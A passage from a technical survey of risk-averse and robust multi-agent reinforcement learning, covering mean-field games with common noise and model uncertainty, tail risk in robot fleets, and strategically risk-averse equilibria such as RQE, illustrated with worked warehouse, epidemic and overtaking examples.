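| Robust, total variation | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |

The robust versions did 4 to 43 per cent better than the ordinary ones. Only the gain for VDN with total variation is clearly larger than the spread between runs, and GroupDR did equally well in that comparison. For QMIX, the gain of 0.042 is smaller than the standard error of either average. When only the season changed, total variation raised returns by 0.02 to 0.05, while contamination slightly lowered the result for VDN.

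The choice of radius matters, and theory gives little help in making it. Qu, Yeh and colleagues chose the radius by testing in two other environments, so a designer who does the same needs some data from outside the training environment.

They also tested contamination in StarCraft by adding noise to the enemy positions that agents observed. A small contamination radius raised the win rate, and a large one made the agents too cautious. Because contamination only lowers the discount factor, the higher win rate shows that a shorter planning horizon helped against the noise, not that the agents had learned to allow for misplaced enemies.

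Robust training sometimes improved performance even in the training environment. Qu, Yeh and colleagues suggest that it offsets errors caused by agents seeing only part of the state and acting separately.

### Bad luck or a wrong model

The two-robot example shows how the aims differ, because a team can be cautious about the odds it knows and still be unprotected when those odds change. If the new routes fail independently, a team that maximises CVaR over the worst half takes both and gets a CVaR of 6. Suppose a software update then makes the routes fail together. Each robot still succeeds half the time, but the team's CVaR drops to 0, so it should have stayed on the usual routes.

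A robust team can make the opposite choice from a risk-averse one. Suppose the usual routes are certain, the new ones fail independently in the nominal model, and the team allows for a total-variation error of 0.25 in the distribution of joint outcomes. The adversary moves a quarter of the probability from both robots succeeding to both failing. This lowers the mean reward for two new routes from 12 to 6, which is still more than the 4 from the usual ones, so the robust team takes the new routes. Even if the nominal model is right, those routes have a one-in-four chance of earning nothing. A team that maximises CVaR over the worst quarter of outcomes therefore scores them 0 and stays on the usual routes.

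## Tail risk in large populations of agents

The difference between independent and shared failures matters even more in a fleet of thousands than in a team of two, because only independent failures almost average out as the fleet grows. A game with a separate state for each of thousands of agents is far too large to solve, so mean-field models track only the mean field μ, where μ(s) is the share of the population in state s.

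### How a population moves

If all agents follow the same policy π, the mean field at the next stage is

μ′(s′) = Σ μ(s) · π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, μ), summed over the states s and actions a.

Each term is the share of agents that start in s, take action a and end up in s′. The transition probabilities may depend on μ, which is how agents influence one another. The equation contains no randomness from individual agents, because if each agent has a 10 per cent chance of a jam, exactly 10 per cent of an infinite population jams.

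Laurière, Neufeld and Park (2026), in *Robust Q-Learning for Mean-Field Control Under Wasserstein Uncertainty in Common Noise*, use an epidemic as one example. People are either infected or susceptible, and 30 per cent of the infected recover at each stage. If i is the infected share, b the transmission rate and u the share of susceptible people who do not keep their distance, then

i′ = 0.7 · i + b · u · i · (1 − i).

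With 10 per cent infected and b = 0.81, the infected share rises to 14.3 per cent if nobody keeps their distance and falls to 7 per cent if everyone does.

In a mean-field game, each agent is self-interested and too small to change μ, so it takes the path of μ as given and chooses the best policy for itself. A mean-field equilibrium is a policy and a path such that the policy is best for an agent facing that path, and the path results when everyone follows the policy. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, introduced these games in the mid-2000s.

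In mean-field control, the agents cooperate. A planner chooses one policy for all of them to maximise the population's average reward, taking into account the policy's effect on μ. Suppose the long aisle gives each robot a reward of 4 and the short aisle gives 10 − 6x, where x is the share of robots in the short aisle. In the game, the short aisle is better for a single robot whenever x is below 1, so all the robots end up there and get 4 each. A planner would send half of them through the short aisle. Those robots would get 7 and the others 4, for an average of 5.5.

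A simple way to look for an equilibrium is to calculate the path under some policy, then the best policy for that path, and repeat both steps until neither changes. This can cycle without converging. Fictitious play is steadier because each new policy responds to the average of all earlier paths.

### Three kinds of tail risk

Tail risk in a population can mean a bad outcome for one typical agent, a bad average outcome across the population, or the outcomes of the worst-off agents. Suppose 10,000 robots each make one trip through the short aisle, with a jam probability of 0.1.

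| Measure | Independent jams | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| One robot's CVaR over its worst fifth of trips | −5 | −5 |
| CVaR of the fleet's average over the worst fifth of runs | about 6.87 | −5 |
| Average of the worst-off fifth of robots, over all runs | −5 | 7 |

If jams are independent, the standard deviation is 9 for one robot's reward and 9/√10,000 = 0.09 for the fleet's average. The average is close to normally distributed, so its CVaR is about 1.4 standard deviations below its mean of 7. But around 1,000 robots jam in every run. The worst-off 2,000 robots include these and about 1,000 that got through, and their average reward is about −5 in every run.

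With a shared failure, the fleet's average reward has the same distribution as one robot's reward, so its CVaR is also −5. The worst-off fifth of robots do no worse than the rest, so their average reward over all runs is 7.

Individual noise makes the robots' rewards unequal, but even a little common noise is enough to make the fleet's total risky. If the rewards of any two robots have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the fleet's average reward is 0.90, compared with 0.09 if the rewards are uncorrelated, and adding robots cannot bring it below 0.9.

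Much of the earlier work on risk-sensitive mean-field games protects the typical agent. In a 2020 model by Naci Saldi, Tamer Başar and Maxim Raginsky, for example, each agent guards against its own bad luck with an exponential utility, the idea behind entropic risk. Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2026) note in *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* that this model does not allow for uncertainty about the path of the mean field.

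This makes sense if 10,000 couriers each own one robot, but it can reduce the total return for a company that owns all of them. With τ = 0.1, each robot scores the short aisle at −0.68 and takes the long one, so the fleet collects 40,000. If jams are independent, the fleet would have collected close to 70,000 in practically every run by taking the short aisle.

### Shocks that hit everyone

Common noise adds a random input to the mean-field equation that is the same for every agent. In the epidemic, this input is the transmission rate. If 10 per cent of agents are infected and nobody keeps their distance, the next infected share is 11.5 per cent at a rate of 0.5, 14.3 per cent at 0.81 and 23.2 per cent at 1.8. The population's path is therefore random, however many agents there are.

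Laurière and colleagues study a planner who does not know the distribution of the common noise. At each stage, an adversary chooses this distribution from all those within a Wasserstein distance m of the nominal one. The distribution of individual noise stays fixed. In the version they test, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved needed to turn one distribution into the other, so moving probability from a mild shock to a severe one uses more of the allowed distance than moving the same probability to a moderate one.

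The value of policy π when the population's distribution is μ satisfies

Q(μ, π) = r(μ, π) + γ · min over p of Σ p(e) · max over π′ of Q(μ′(e), π′),

where r(μ, π) is the population's average reward, p is the distribution that the adversary chooses, and μ′(e) is the next mean field if the common shock is e. The minimum covers only the shocks, so the planner protects the fleet's average and not individual robots.

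At m = 0, the planner maximises the mean and would send the whole fleet through the short aisle despite a known 10 per cent chance of a shared failure. If the designers code a failure as 1 and normal operation as 0, m works like a total-variation radius, and the two aisles again tie at 0.1.

The state in this problem is a distribution, so a table would need infinitely many rows. Laurière and colleagues round each distribution to a grid. With three individual states and shares in steps of one fifth, there are 21 distributions, and with four states and steps of one eighth there are 165. They prove that their learning algorithm comes within the rounding error of the correct values if γ is below 1/3 and other conditions hold. Their experiments use γ values of 0.5 and 0.9, so the theorem does not cover them.

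In the first experiment, banks are distressed, normal or well capitalised, and a common shock moves them all down a level, leaves them unchanged or moves them up a level, with nominal probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. When the shock was always negative in the test, the average discounted reward was −5.119 for the ordinary planner and −3.230 for a planner with m = 0.6. Part of this gain came from training, which left the ordinary planner further from its own optimum. Under the nominal probabilities, all but very small radii lowered the reward.

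The test distribution lies at a Wasserstein distance of 1 from the nominal one, outside the ambiguity set of the planner that did best. A planner with m = 1, whose set contains the test distribution, did slightly worse. The adversary can choose from many harmful distributions, and preparing for all of them reduces performance even when one of them occurs.

The gains in the epidemics were smaller. With the transmission rate always at its highest, robustness raised the reward from −1.175 to −1.138 in the simple model. In a model with two more states, for people who are not yet infectious and people who have recovered, the reward rose from −2.775 to −2.650.

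Zaman, Laurière and colleagues had earlier dealt with disturbances with no known probabilities in *Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In their model, states change linearly, costs are quadratic, and each agent sees its own state and the population's average. A policy has attenuation level g if its cost is never more than g² times the total squared size of the disturbances and random noise. At a level of 3, for example, the cost is at most nine times that total. As with entropic risk, the adversary can do anything, but the more it disturbs the system, the larger its penalty.

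The problem splits into two separate games, one about how far the agents stray from the average and one about the average itself. The known condition for reaching a given level has a part for each game, so a designer can check whether the obstacle is unequal agents or a shared drift. A single score would not show which it is. Zaman and colleagues give this condition only for an infinite population, because the standard theory does not cover a finite number of agents with such limited information.

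### When everyone has the same wrong model

An error in the transition probabilities is like common noise, because it affects all agents in the same direction. If the true jam probability is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a fleet of 10,000 averages 4 instead of 7. Because the fleet is so large, the standard deviation of this average is only 0.12, so the loss is almost certain.

In *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an adversary chooses one set of transition probabilities for the whole population at each stage. In an ordinary mean-field game, an agent can calculate the path of the population distribution μ in advance, so it needs to observe only its own state. Here an agent cannot calculate that path, even if it knows everyone's policy, because the path also depends on the adversary's choices. Policies in the paper can therefore depend on the current μ as well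 as the agent's own state. For example, a robot could take the short aisle when few others have broken down and avoid it when many have.

They also simplify the search for an equilibrium. If no agent can gain more than ε by changing its action at the first stage alone, no agent can gain more than 2ε/(1 − γ) by changing its whole policy. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this bound is 20ε. They prove that equilibria exist for any finite number of agents. For the infinite game, they show existence only indirectly, as a limit of finite equilibria, and in a two-state example that they solve exactly.

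*Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches* (Wang, 2026) does prove that equilibria exist in general, but under a different definition. Policies depend only on the agent's own state, and an equilibrium consists of a policy, a worst-case environment for that policy, and a population distribution that stays constant when everyone follows the policy in that environment. The agents therefore plan for a population that has already settled into the worst case. If the real environment is milder, the population will differ from the one they planned for. In a related 2024 model by Langner and colleagues, the transition probabilities are also part of the equilibrium. Liang and colleagues object that unknown probabilities are a fact about the system, which agents should respond to as events unfold.

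Wang's algorithm repeats three steps. It computes the best robust policy for the current distribution, finds the worst environment for that policy, and moves the distribution part of the way towards the one that this policy and environment produce. It converges if the effect of the population's starting point fades quickly and the population reacts only weakly to changes in μ. The computation does not grow with the number of agents, whereas the robust recursion for ordinary Markov games needs a value for every joint action.

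In Wang's tests, agents moved around a ring towards a goal and lost reward in crowded places. As the radius of the uncertainty set grew, the robust policy kept much more of its value than the ordinary one. But the tests scored both policies by their worst-case value, which is what the robust policy maximises, so they show that the algorithm works but provide little evidence about how the policies would perform under realistic errors.

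### An uncertain starting point

Even with the right transition model, agents can be wrong about the population's initial state. Jeloka and colleagues give the example of a mistaken report of no infections. People who believe it see no reason to quarantine. They observe only their own health, so they do not notice the mistake as the disease spreads.

Suppose the population is free of disease with probability 0.99 and has a small but persistent infected group with probability 0.01. A policy that maximises the average all but ignores the second case. To prevent this, Jeloka and colleagues apply entropic risk to the starting distribution. If Γ(k) is the probability of starting distribution k, and V(k) is the agent's expected return from its current state when the population started there, its score is

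−(1/τ) · log Σ Γ(k) · exp(−τ · V(k)), summed over k.

For example, suppose the population has a 1 per cent chance of being infected. Normal life is worth 0 if the population is healthy and −100 if it is infected, while quarantine is worth −5 in both cases. Normal life is worth −1 on average, so it is the better choice. With entropic risk, quarantine becomes better once τ exceeds about 0.028. At that point, the imaginary adversary has raised the probability of infection from 1 to about 14 per cent.

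V(k) already averages over individual luck, so the score reflects only uncertainty about the population. The score also uses the same Γ at every stage and in every state, so an agent that has caught the disease still assigns a probability of 0.99 to the disease-free population.

Jeloka and colleagues add a regulariser, which makes agents favour better actions without always choosing the best one. The resulting equilibrium, the mean-field risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (MF-RQE), is a large-population version of the RQE that Mazumdar and colleagues defined for finitely many players. It always exists under Jeloka and colleagues' smoothness conditions, and repeated best responses and fictitious play both converge to it if the regulariser is strong enough.

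The MF-RQE experiments do not test the rare starting distributions that motivate the method. The epidemic experiment has four possible starting distributions, each with a probability of 0.2 or 0.3. The MF-RQE policy had an average return of −22.165, compared with −22.135 for a policy trained to maximise the average and −22.003 for the best policy trained on a single starting distribution. The margin of error was about 0.06 for each. In a congestion game, all the average returns were between −3.295 and −3.290.

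The other reported measure is exploitability, defined here as the largest difference between a policy and the best risk-averse response to the paths it produces. It is zero for the MF-RQE by definition, so it confirms that the algorithm converged. The return from the worst starting distribution would have been a more direct test of robustness.

### What other populations might do

The uncertainty often comes from another population with its own interests. *Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras, 2026) gives the example of a market where trading programs have to allow for herding and panic selling by human investors. In the paper, each population maximises its expected reward under the worst path the other populations could take.

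The ambiguity set allows another population's distribution to differ from its nominal one by at most ε in total variation at each stage. Unlike in robust Markov games, the path of distributions must also be feasible, meaning that the other population could produce it by following some policy from its known starting point. For example, if a rival fleet leaves the depot and moves one aisle per stage, the adversary cannot place it on the far side of the warehouse after one stage.

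An equilibrium exists for every ε. At ε = 1, where only feasibility limits the adversary, an idealised continuous-time version of fictitious play also converges, with exploitability shrinking in proportion to 1/time. The proof requires that a population's reward splits into one part that depends on the other populations and another that depends on its own distribution and discourages crowding.

Jeloka and colleagues tested policies for ε = 1 by changing the other populations' paths and measuring how far the reward fell in the worst tenth of cases. The robust policies lost less than the ordinary ones in all four main tests. Subtracting each loss from the nominal reward gives a less favourable picture:

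| Test | Ordinary, nominal | Ordinary, worst tenth | Robust, nominal | Robust, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another population on a grid | 7.67 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Chasing, three populations | 12.13 | 10.97 | 12.05 | 10.95 |
| Chasing, four populations | 11.91 | 10.65 | 11.78 | 10.65 |
| Stock trading | 136.65 | 111.44 | 130.56 | 108.47 |

The robust policy earned more in the worst tenth of cases only on the grid, where it gained 0.04 but its nominal reward was 7.32 lower. The robust population there spread out instead of following the non-robust population's expected route. In stock trading, the robust policy earned less both nominally and in the worst tenth of cases. Its reward fell less between the two, but that is little use to an investor who ends up with less money. The comparison may still understate the benefit of robustness, because the test paths were sampled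 around each equilibrium, while the robust policies are designed for the worst feasible path.

### Chaos from learning about rare disasters

An equilibrium helps only if the population reaches it. Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, study travellers who choose between two routes every day, one of which has a small risk of a severe accident. Let x be the share on the risky route and q the travellers' shared belief about the probability of an accident. Then

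x′ = x / ( x + (1 − x) · exp(a · (x − b + cq)) ),

q′ = (1 − k) · q + k · (p₀ + p₁x).

b is the share at which the routes would be equally slow without accidents. Travellers react more strongly to cost differences when a is larger, and they revise their belief faster when k is larger. The actual risk, p₀ + p₁x, rises with traffic. The weight c is the severity of an accident divided by 1 − α, where α is a confidence level. This weighting is a simplified form of CVaR.

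In equilibrium, the share of travellers who take the risky route is x = (b − cp₀)/(1 + cp₁). Suppose b = 0.7, the severity is 5, α = 0.95, and p₀ and p₁ are both 0.001. Then c is 100 and about 55 per cent of travellers take the risky route, compared with 70 per cent if they ignored accidents.

If the travellers react too strongly, many leave the crowded route at once, the other route fills up, and they return. Metaxas and Sapsis find that this can produce regular cycles or chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting point lead to completely different sequences. A stable equilibrium can exist alongside a chaotic pattern, in which case the starting point determines which one the population reaches.

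Risk aversion is not the only cause of instability. Without the term cq, the population is sure to settle only if a is at most 2/(b(1 − b)), or about 9.5 for b = 0.7, and it can become chaotic when a is well above that limit. The shared belief adds new kinds of instability, but at very high values of a it makes the population's behaviour periodic and therefore predictable again.

Even in the chaotic cases, the long-run average of x approaches its equilibrium value, but the swings raise the average congestion cost. For example, if b = 0.7 and the share on the risky route alternates between 30 and 80 per cent, the ordinary congestion cost per traveller is about 27 per cent higher than if the share stayed at its average of 55 per cent. The travellers create this common shock themselves, because they all hold the same belief and react to it in the same way. The finding comes from analysing the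 two equations, not from observed traffic, and travellers with different beliefs might behave differently.

### Small fleets and mixed fleets

Real populations are finite, and individual noise matters more in small ones. For 25 robots that jam independently, the CVaR of the fleet's average over the worst fifth of runs is about 4.3, so the short aisle is barely better than the long one, although an infinite population would have no risk.

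For games, Jeloka and colleagues prove that the mean-field policy from an MF-RQE is close to an equilibrium when N agents use it, provided N is large. Liang and colleagues prove the same for equilibria whose policies vary continuously with the population's distribution. They also show that limits of equilibria of finite-population games are equilibria of the infinite-population game. *Beyond Nominal Equilibria* has no such bound for games with several populations.

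Wang shows that the mean-field approximation can fail completely in robust games. In the game with infinitely many agents, the adversary changes one agent's transitions while the rest of the population stays the same, but with N agents it can change everyone's transitions and push the population into a distribution that hurts that agent. Wang constructs a game in which, with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent can gain at least 8 by abandoning the mean-field policy, however many agents there are.

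An extra assumption rules this out by requiring the agent's experience in the finite game to approach its experience in the infinite one as the number of agents, N, grows. If the difference at stage t shrinks like (1 + t)/√N, an agent's possible gain is at most a constant divided by (1 − γ)²√N. With 100 times as many agents, the bound is ten times smaller. But when γ = 0.9, (1 − γ)²√N is only 1 for 10,000 agents, so the bound is no smaller than the constant.

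Most of these models also assume identical agents with identical policies. Jeloka and colleagues warn that identical policies can perform arbitrarily badly if rewards or transitions change abruptly with the population's distribution. The assumption also fails if one agent, such as a truck that can block every aisle, matters much more than the others. A model with several populations allows for different types of agents, but each type must still include many agents.

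Differences between agents change who bears the risk. Suppose half the robots have new wheels and jam 2 per cent of the time, while the other half have old wheels and jam 18 per cent of the time. The average jam probability is still 0.1, and the fleet still averages 7 per trip. If the robots were identical, each one's average would approach 7 over many trips. In the mixed fleet, the average approaches 9.4 for robots with new wheels and 4.6 for those with old wheels, so the gap remains however many trips they make.

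## Risk aversion toward the other players' choices

A strategically risk-averse player takes the environment as given and guards against changes in the other players' strategies, π₋ᵢ. It scores each of its policies as if an adversary could change those strategies, either within a fixed limit or at a penalty. The designers of a robust Markov game fix the centre of the ambiguity set before training, but here the centre is the other players' equilibrium strategies, which depend on how cautious every player is.

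Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate the risk with two cars that approach each other on a two-lane road. Each is stuck behind a slow tractor and can stay in its lane or overtake. One driver's payoffs are:

| | Other car stays | Other car overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 5 | 0 |
| Overtake | 20 | −50 |

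The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one car always overtakes and the other always stays in its lane. In the third, each driver overtakes with probability 3/13, or about 23 per cent. Both choices are then worth 3.85 on average, and both cars overtake at once in 5.3 per cent of plays.

### What counts as a cautious choice

*Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games* (Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi, 2020) studies players who get only one try, such as a small company that would have to stake everything on entering the smartphone market. Each player chooses the action most likely to bring the highest payoff in that single play. The paper proves that every finite game has an equilibrium of such players.

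In one of their games, the only Nash equilibrium gives each player 4 on average, but the payoff is about 2 with probability 0.6 and about 7 with probability 0.4. A player who switches actions gets about 3, which is the better result 60 per cent of the time, so a player who wants the better result more often would leave the equilibrium. The risk comes from random payoffs and would remain even if the opponent's choice were certain.

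This rule counts how often an action is better than the alternative and ignores by how much. In the overtaking game, overtaking is better whenever the other car stays in its lane, so a driver overtakes as long as the other car overtakes less than half the time. In the symmetric equilibrium, each car overtakes half the time, and both overtake in a quarter of plays, nearly five times as often as in the Nash equilibrium. Changing the −50 to −5,000 would not change this equilibrium. The warehouse robot would likewise take the short aisle because it is better than the long one on nine trips out of ten.

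Slumbers and colleagues take the size of a loss into account. In their approach, a player maximises its mean payoff minus a weight w times the variance caused by the opponent's choices. The player must also give every action at least a small probability, which represents mistakes. They prove that an equilibrium always exists in finite games.

Suppose the minimum is 1 per cent and the other car overtakes only by mistake. The payoff variance is 0.32 for a driver who stays in lane as often as possible and 47.6 for one who overtakes as often as possible. Slumbers and colleagues round the mean payoffs to 5 and 20 and calculate that staying is better once w exceeds 0.32. With exact means, the threshold is 0.30. But a mixture of the two strategies beats both for any w between about 0.16 and 1.97. At w = 0.3, the driver does best by overtaking about half the time.

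Because each driver reacts to the other, there is more than one equilibrium at w = 0.3. The penalty makes the drivers more careful but doesn't determine which one should give way. In one equilibrium, the first car overtakes half the time and the second overtakes only by mistake. In another, each overtakes about 4 per cent of the time, and both overtake in about 0.2 per cent of plays.

A third approach considers the worst case over an ambiguity set of strategies the other players might use. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) define this set as all strategies within a given radius of the ones the other players actually play. They measure the radius by optimal transport, which includes the Wasserstein distance used for common shocks, and the designers choose how far apart any two actions are. In a strategically robust equilibrium,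 each player's strategy has the highest worst-case payoff over this set.

With only two actions, this distance equals total variation. At a radius of 0.1, each driver therefore plans for the other car to overtake 10 percentage points more often than it does. In the symmetric equilibrium, the rate of overtaking falls from 23 to 13 per cent. Once the radius exceeds 0.231, both cars always stay in their lanes and receive a payoff of 5 each, compared with 3.85 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium. Lanzetti and colleagues report that robustness often raised every player's payoff in their experiments too.

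A radius of zero gives the Nash equilibrium. With a very large radius, each player uses its security strategy, also called maximin play, which maximizes the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In a two-player zero-sum game, the radius makes no difference, because a Nash strategy is already a security strategy.

The useful cases often lie between Nash equilibrium and security strategies. In another of the paper's examples, a self-driving vehicle can maintain its speed, slow down or stop as a family decides whether to cross the road. In one Nash equilibrium, the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits. If the family crosses after all, the vehicle gets a payoff of −50 and the family −100. If both sides use their security strategies, the vehicle stops and the family waits, so neither makes progress. The sensible outcome is for the vehicle to slow down while the family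 waits. This is a strategically robust equilibrium at a suitable radius, but not a Nash equilibrium.

An ambiguity set based on KL divergence would not help here. The family never crosses in the first equilibrium, so the set would contain only waiting. With optimal transport, the adversary can move probability to any action and coordinate the deviations of several opponents.

### Testing variance-averse agents

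To apply their equilibrium to larger games, Slumbers and colleagues use policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that builds up a population of trained policies:

1. Play the policies against one another and enter the average results in a payoff table.
2. Find an equilibrium of this table, which gives each policy a probability.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with these probabilities, and add it to the population.
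4. Repeat.

They use the variance penalty both to find the equilibrium and to train the new policy. For comparison, they trained agents by self-play and with four versions of PSRO that ignore variance.

The first test was a stag hunt on a grid of 25 squares. An agent gets a reward of 2 for gathering a plant. Two agents that reach the stag together get 5 each, but an agent that meets it alone is gored and loses 2. The variance-averse agents gathered 19.9 plants and caught 0.5 stags on average. Self-play agents gathered 1.2 plants and caught 28.8 stags, and earned more than four times as much. Caution also didn't prevent injuries. The variance-averse agents were gored 5.7 times on average, more often than the agents from four of the five other methods.

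However, agents from the Nash version of PSRO were gored many times when paired with variance-averse agents, because they kept hunting the stag while their partners kept gathering plants. The cautious strategy gives up a large reward when both agents hunt reliably, but it is the better choice when a partner doesn't.

The second test was a driving simulation of the overtaking game, with a reward of −2 for a crash and 2 for arriving. Slumbers and colleagues report that variance-averse agents crashed an average of 5.5 times in 50 test episodes, compared with 38.5 for self-play, the best of the other methods. The variance-averse agents waited behind the slow traffic until the oncoming lane was clear, while the Nash agents overtook immediately.

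It's not clear how much of this improvement comes from risk aversion. The variance-averse agents also had the highest mean reward, 4.36 compared with 1.60 for the next best method. The other methods were supposed to maximise mean reward and failed to. A well-trained risk-neutral driver would have avoided most of these crashes too, so the variance penalty may simply have made a good policy easier to find. Each method's agents drove only with agents from their own population, so the crash figures are weak evidence of how safely they would drive among unfamiliar drivers.

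### Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

Mazumdar and colleagues combine strategic risk aversion with bounded rationality, the assumption that players choose better actions more often, but not always. In a one-shot game, player i maximises

Fᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = min over p of { Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) · p(a₋ᵢ) · rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + D(p, π₋ᵢ)/τᵢ } − εᵢ · ν(πᵢ),

where the sum runs over all joint actions. The adversary replaces the others' strategies π₋ᵢ with p and incurs a penalty D for the difference. By the dual representation theorem, each suitable penalty corresponds to a convex risk measure, and KL divergence gives entropic risk. The last term is a regulariser that makes the player spread its choices, and εᵢ sets its strength. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) is a set of strategies from which no player can raise its F by deviating alone. The MF-RQE is its mean-field version.

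A common regulariser is negative entropy, ν(π) = Σ π(a) · log π(a). A risk-neutral player then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(value/ε). If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the player chooses it 73 per cent of the time at ε = 1 and more than 99.9 per cent of the time at ε = 0.1.

As τ goes to zero, the RQE becomes the ordinary quantal response equilibrium of risk-neutral players who make mistakes. If ε also goes to zero, the players stop making mistakes and the RQE becomes a Nash equilibrium. If τ instead grows without limit, the penalty disappears, and for small ε each player approaches its security strategy.

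Under a KL penalty, the adversary cannot give any probability to actions that the other players never choose. Bounded rationality also removes this limitation, because the usual regularisers make players choose every action with positive probability. The adversary can then make any action more likely, but making a very rare action likely still incurs a large penalty unless τ is large.

### Which randomness should count

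In Mazumdar and colleagues' model, players are averse to randomness in the other players' choices but not in their own. If they were also averse to their own randomness, an equilibrium might not exist.

Suppose the warehouse robot still gets 4 in the long aisle, but a rival can now block the short one. The robot gets 10 in the short aisle if it is clear and −20 if it is blocked. The rival gets 1 if it blocks the short aisle when the robot takes it or works elsewhere when the robot doesn't, and 0 otherwise. No pair of fixed choices is stable. In the Nash equilibrium, the robot takes the short aisle half the time and the rival blocks it 20 per cent of the time.

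Now suppose the robot subtracts 0.01 times the variance of its final reward, whatever the source of that variance. Both aisles score 4 if the rival blocks the short one about 16 per cent of the time. At that rate, the short aisle's mean reward is about 5.2 and the long aisle's is 4, so choosing between them at random adds variance. Every mixture therefore scores less than 4, and the robot never randomises. Whichever aisle it chooses, the rival's response makes the other aisle score higher, so there is no equilibrium.

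There is an equilibrium again if the robot averages over its own random choice of aisle before calculating the penalty. When it takes each aisle half the time, the average is 7 if the short aisle is free and −8 if it is blocked. Randomising now lowers the penalty because it cuts the gap between the two cases from 30 to 15. In equilibrium, the robot takes the short aisle half the time and the rival blocks it 16 per cent of the time.

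In 2010, Amos Fiat and Christos Papadimitriou studied players who are averse to all randomness. According to Mazumdar and colleagues, Fiat and Papadimitriou showed that games between such players may have no equilibrium and that deciding whether one exists can be NP-complete. Under their own definition, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that every finite game has a risk-averse equilibrium for any convex risk measure with a continuous penalty.

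They combine a player's own choice with its risk measure in two ways. Aggregate risk aversion averages over the player's own actions and then applies the risk measure to the result, as Slumbers and colleagues do with variance. Action-dependent risk aversion applies the risk measure to each action and then averages the scores.

For example, suppose another robot leaves either the left or the right exit clear with equal probability, and the first robot gets 10 for choosing the clear exit and 0 for the other. If the first robot chooses by tossing a coin, its average reward over the toss is 5 whichever exit is clear. Its aggregate score is therefore 5, with no reduction for risk, even though it gets 0 half the time. The action-dependent score treats each exit as a gamble between 0 and 10. With entropic risk and τ = 0.1, each exit scores 3.8, and so does the coin toss.

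For given strategies, the action-dependent score is never higher than the aggregate one, because the adversary can choose a different p for each action. Mazumdar and colleagues describe the action-dependent version as less conservative, but it can make players far more cautious. In the symmetric equilibrium of the overtaking game with entropic risk, τ = 0.1 and no bounded rationality, each car overtakes 9 per cent of the time under aggregate risk aversion and 0.3 per cent under the action-dependent version.

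### Why an RQE can be easier to compute

Nash equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute, and risk aversion alone doesn't change this. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that finding a strategically robust equilibrium is also in PPAD, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. It isn't easier in general either, since a radius of zero is the Nash problem itself. For the RQE, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that players can compute an equilibrium efficiently whatever the payoffs, provided they are sufficiently risk-averse and random. For aggregate risk aversion, the argument runs as follows:

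1. **One adversary per player.** Treat the adversary in each player's objective as a separate participant. A game with n players then has 2n participants, and in any Nash equilibrium of this larger game, the original players' strategies form an RQE.
2. **Payoffs that cancel.** Player i's payoff table now affects only player i and its adversary, and whatever one gains from it, the other loses. The other players affect player i only through the penalty D, which does not depend on the payoffs.
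3. **A measure of risk aversion.** The penalty must be convex in both strategies together. Let ξ be the smallest weight for which D/τ − ξ · ν is concave in the other players' strategies. For KL divergence and the log-barrier regulariser, ν(π) = −Σ log π(a), this weight is 1/τ, so it falls as players become more risk-averse.
4. **Enough bounded rationality.** With two players, ε₁ · ε₂ must be at least ξ₁ · ξ₂. With more players, each player's ε must be at least the sum of the corresponding weights ξ for all the others. For n identical players, this means ε ≥ (n − 1) · ξ.
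5. **The collapse of the CCE.** Take any coarse correlated equilibrium of the larger game and let every participant independently play its average strategy. These averages form a Nash equilibrium, so the original players' averages form an RQE.
6. **Learning.** Simple no-regret algorithms approach a CCE, and by step 5 its averages are an RQE.

Step 5 is surprising because a CCE normally depends on the correlation between the players' actions. For identical players, the proof starts from the fact that no participant gains by ignoring the device. With the convexity from step 3, this implies that each participant does at least as well under the device as when everyone plays their averages. When the payoffs are added up over all participants, the payoff tables cancel and only the regularisers remain. The condition in step 4 makes this total at least as high when everyone plays their averages as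 under the device. Both can be true only if each participant does equally well either way, so no one can gain by deviating from the averages. For players with different parameters, the proof uses a weighted total.

Action-dependent risk aversion leads to a similar result under stricter conditions.

### What players give up

The theorem doesn't make Nash equilibria easier to find. As players approach risk neutrality, ξ grows without limit, so the required ε does too. The tractable region therefore excludes the neighbourhood of the Nash equilibrium.

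The overtaking game shows what this costs. With entropic risk, log-barrier regularisers and identical drivers, ε must be at least 1/τ. The following are the symmetric equilibria at this minimum:

| Risk aversion τ | Smallest ε | Each car overtakes | Both overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 47% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 0.05% |

At τ = 0.1, risk aversion alone would lower the rate of overtaking from 23 to 9 per cent, but the randomness that the theorem requires raises it back to 23. Drivers with τ = 0.01 behave almost randomly and are far more dangerous than risk-neutral drivers playing the Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is both safe and easy to compute only for the most risk-averse drivers.

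A newcomer who ignores the risk could do very well against these cautious drivers. When the other car overtakes 2 per cent of the time, a driver who always overtakes averages 18.5, compared with about 5 in the RQE. The RQE driver deliberately gives up expected payoff to avoid the −50, so an RQE is stable only among players with the assumed preferences.

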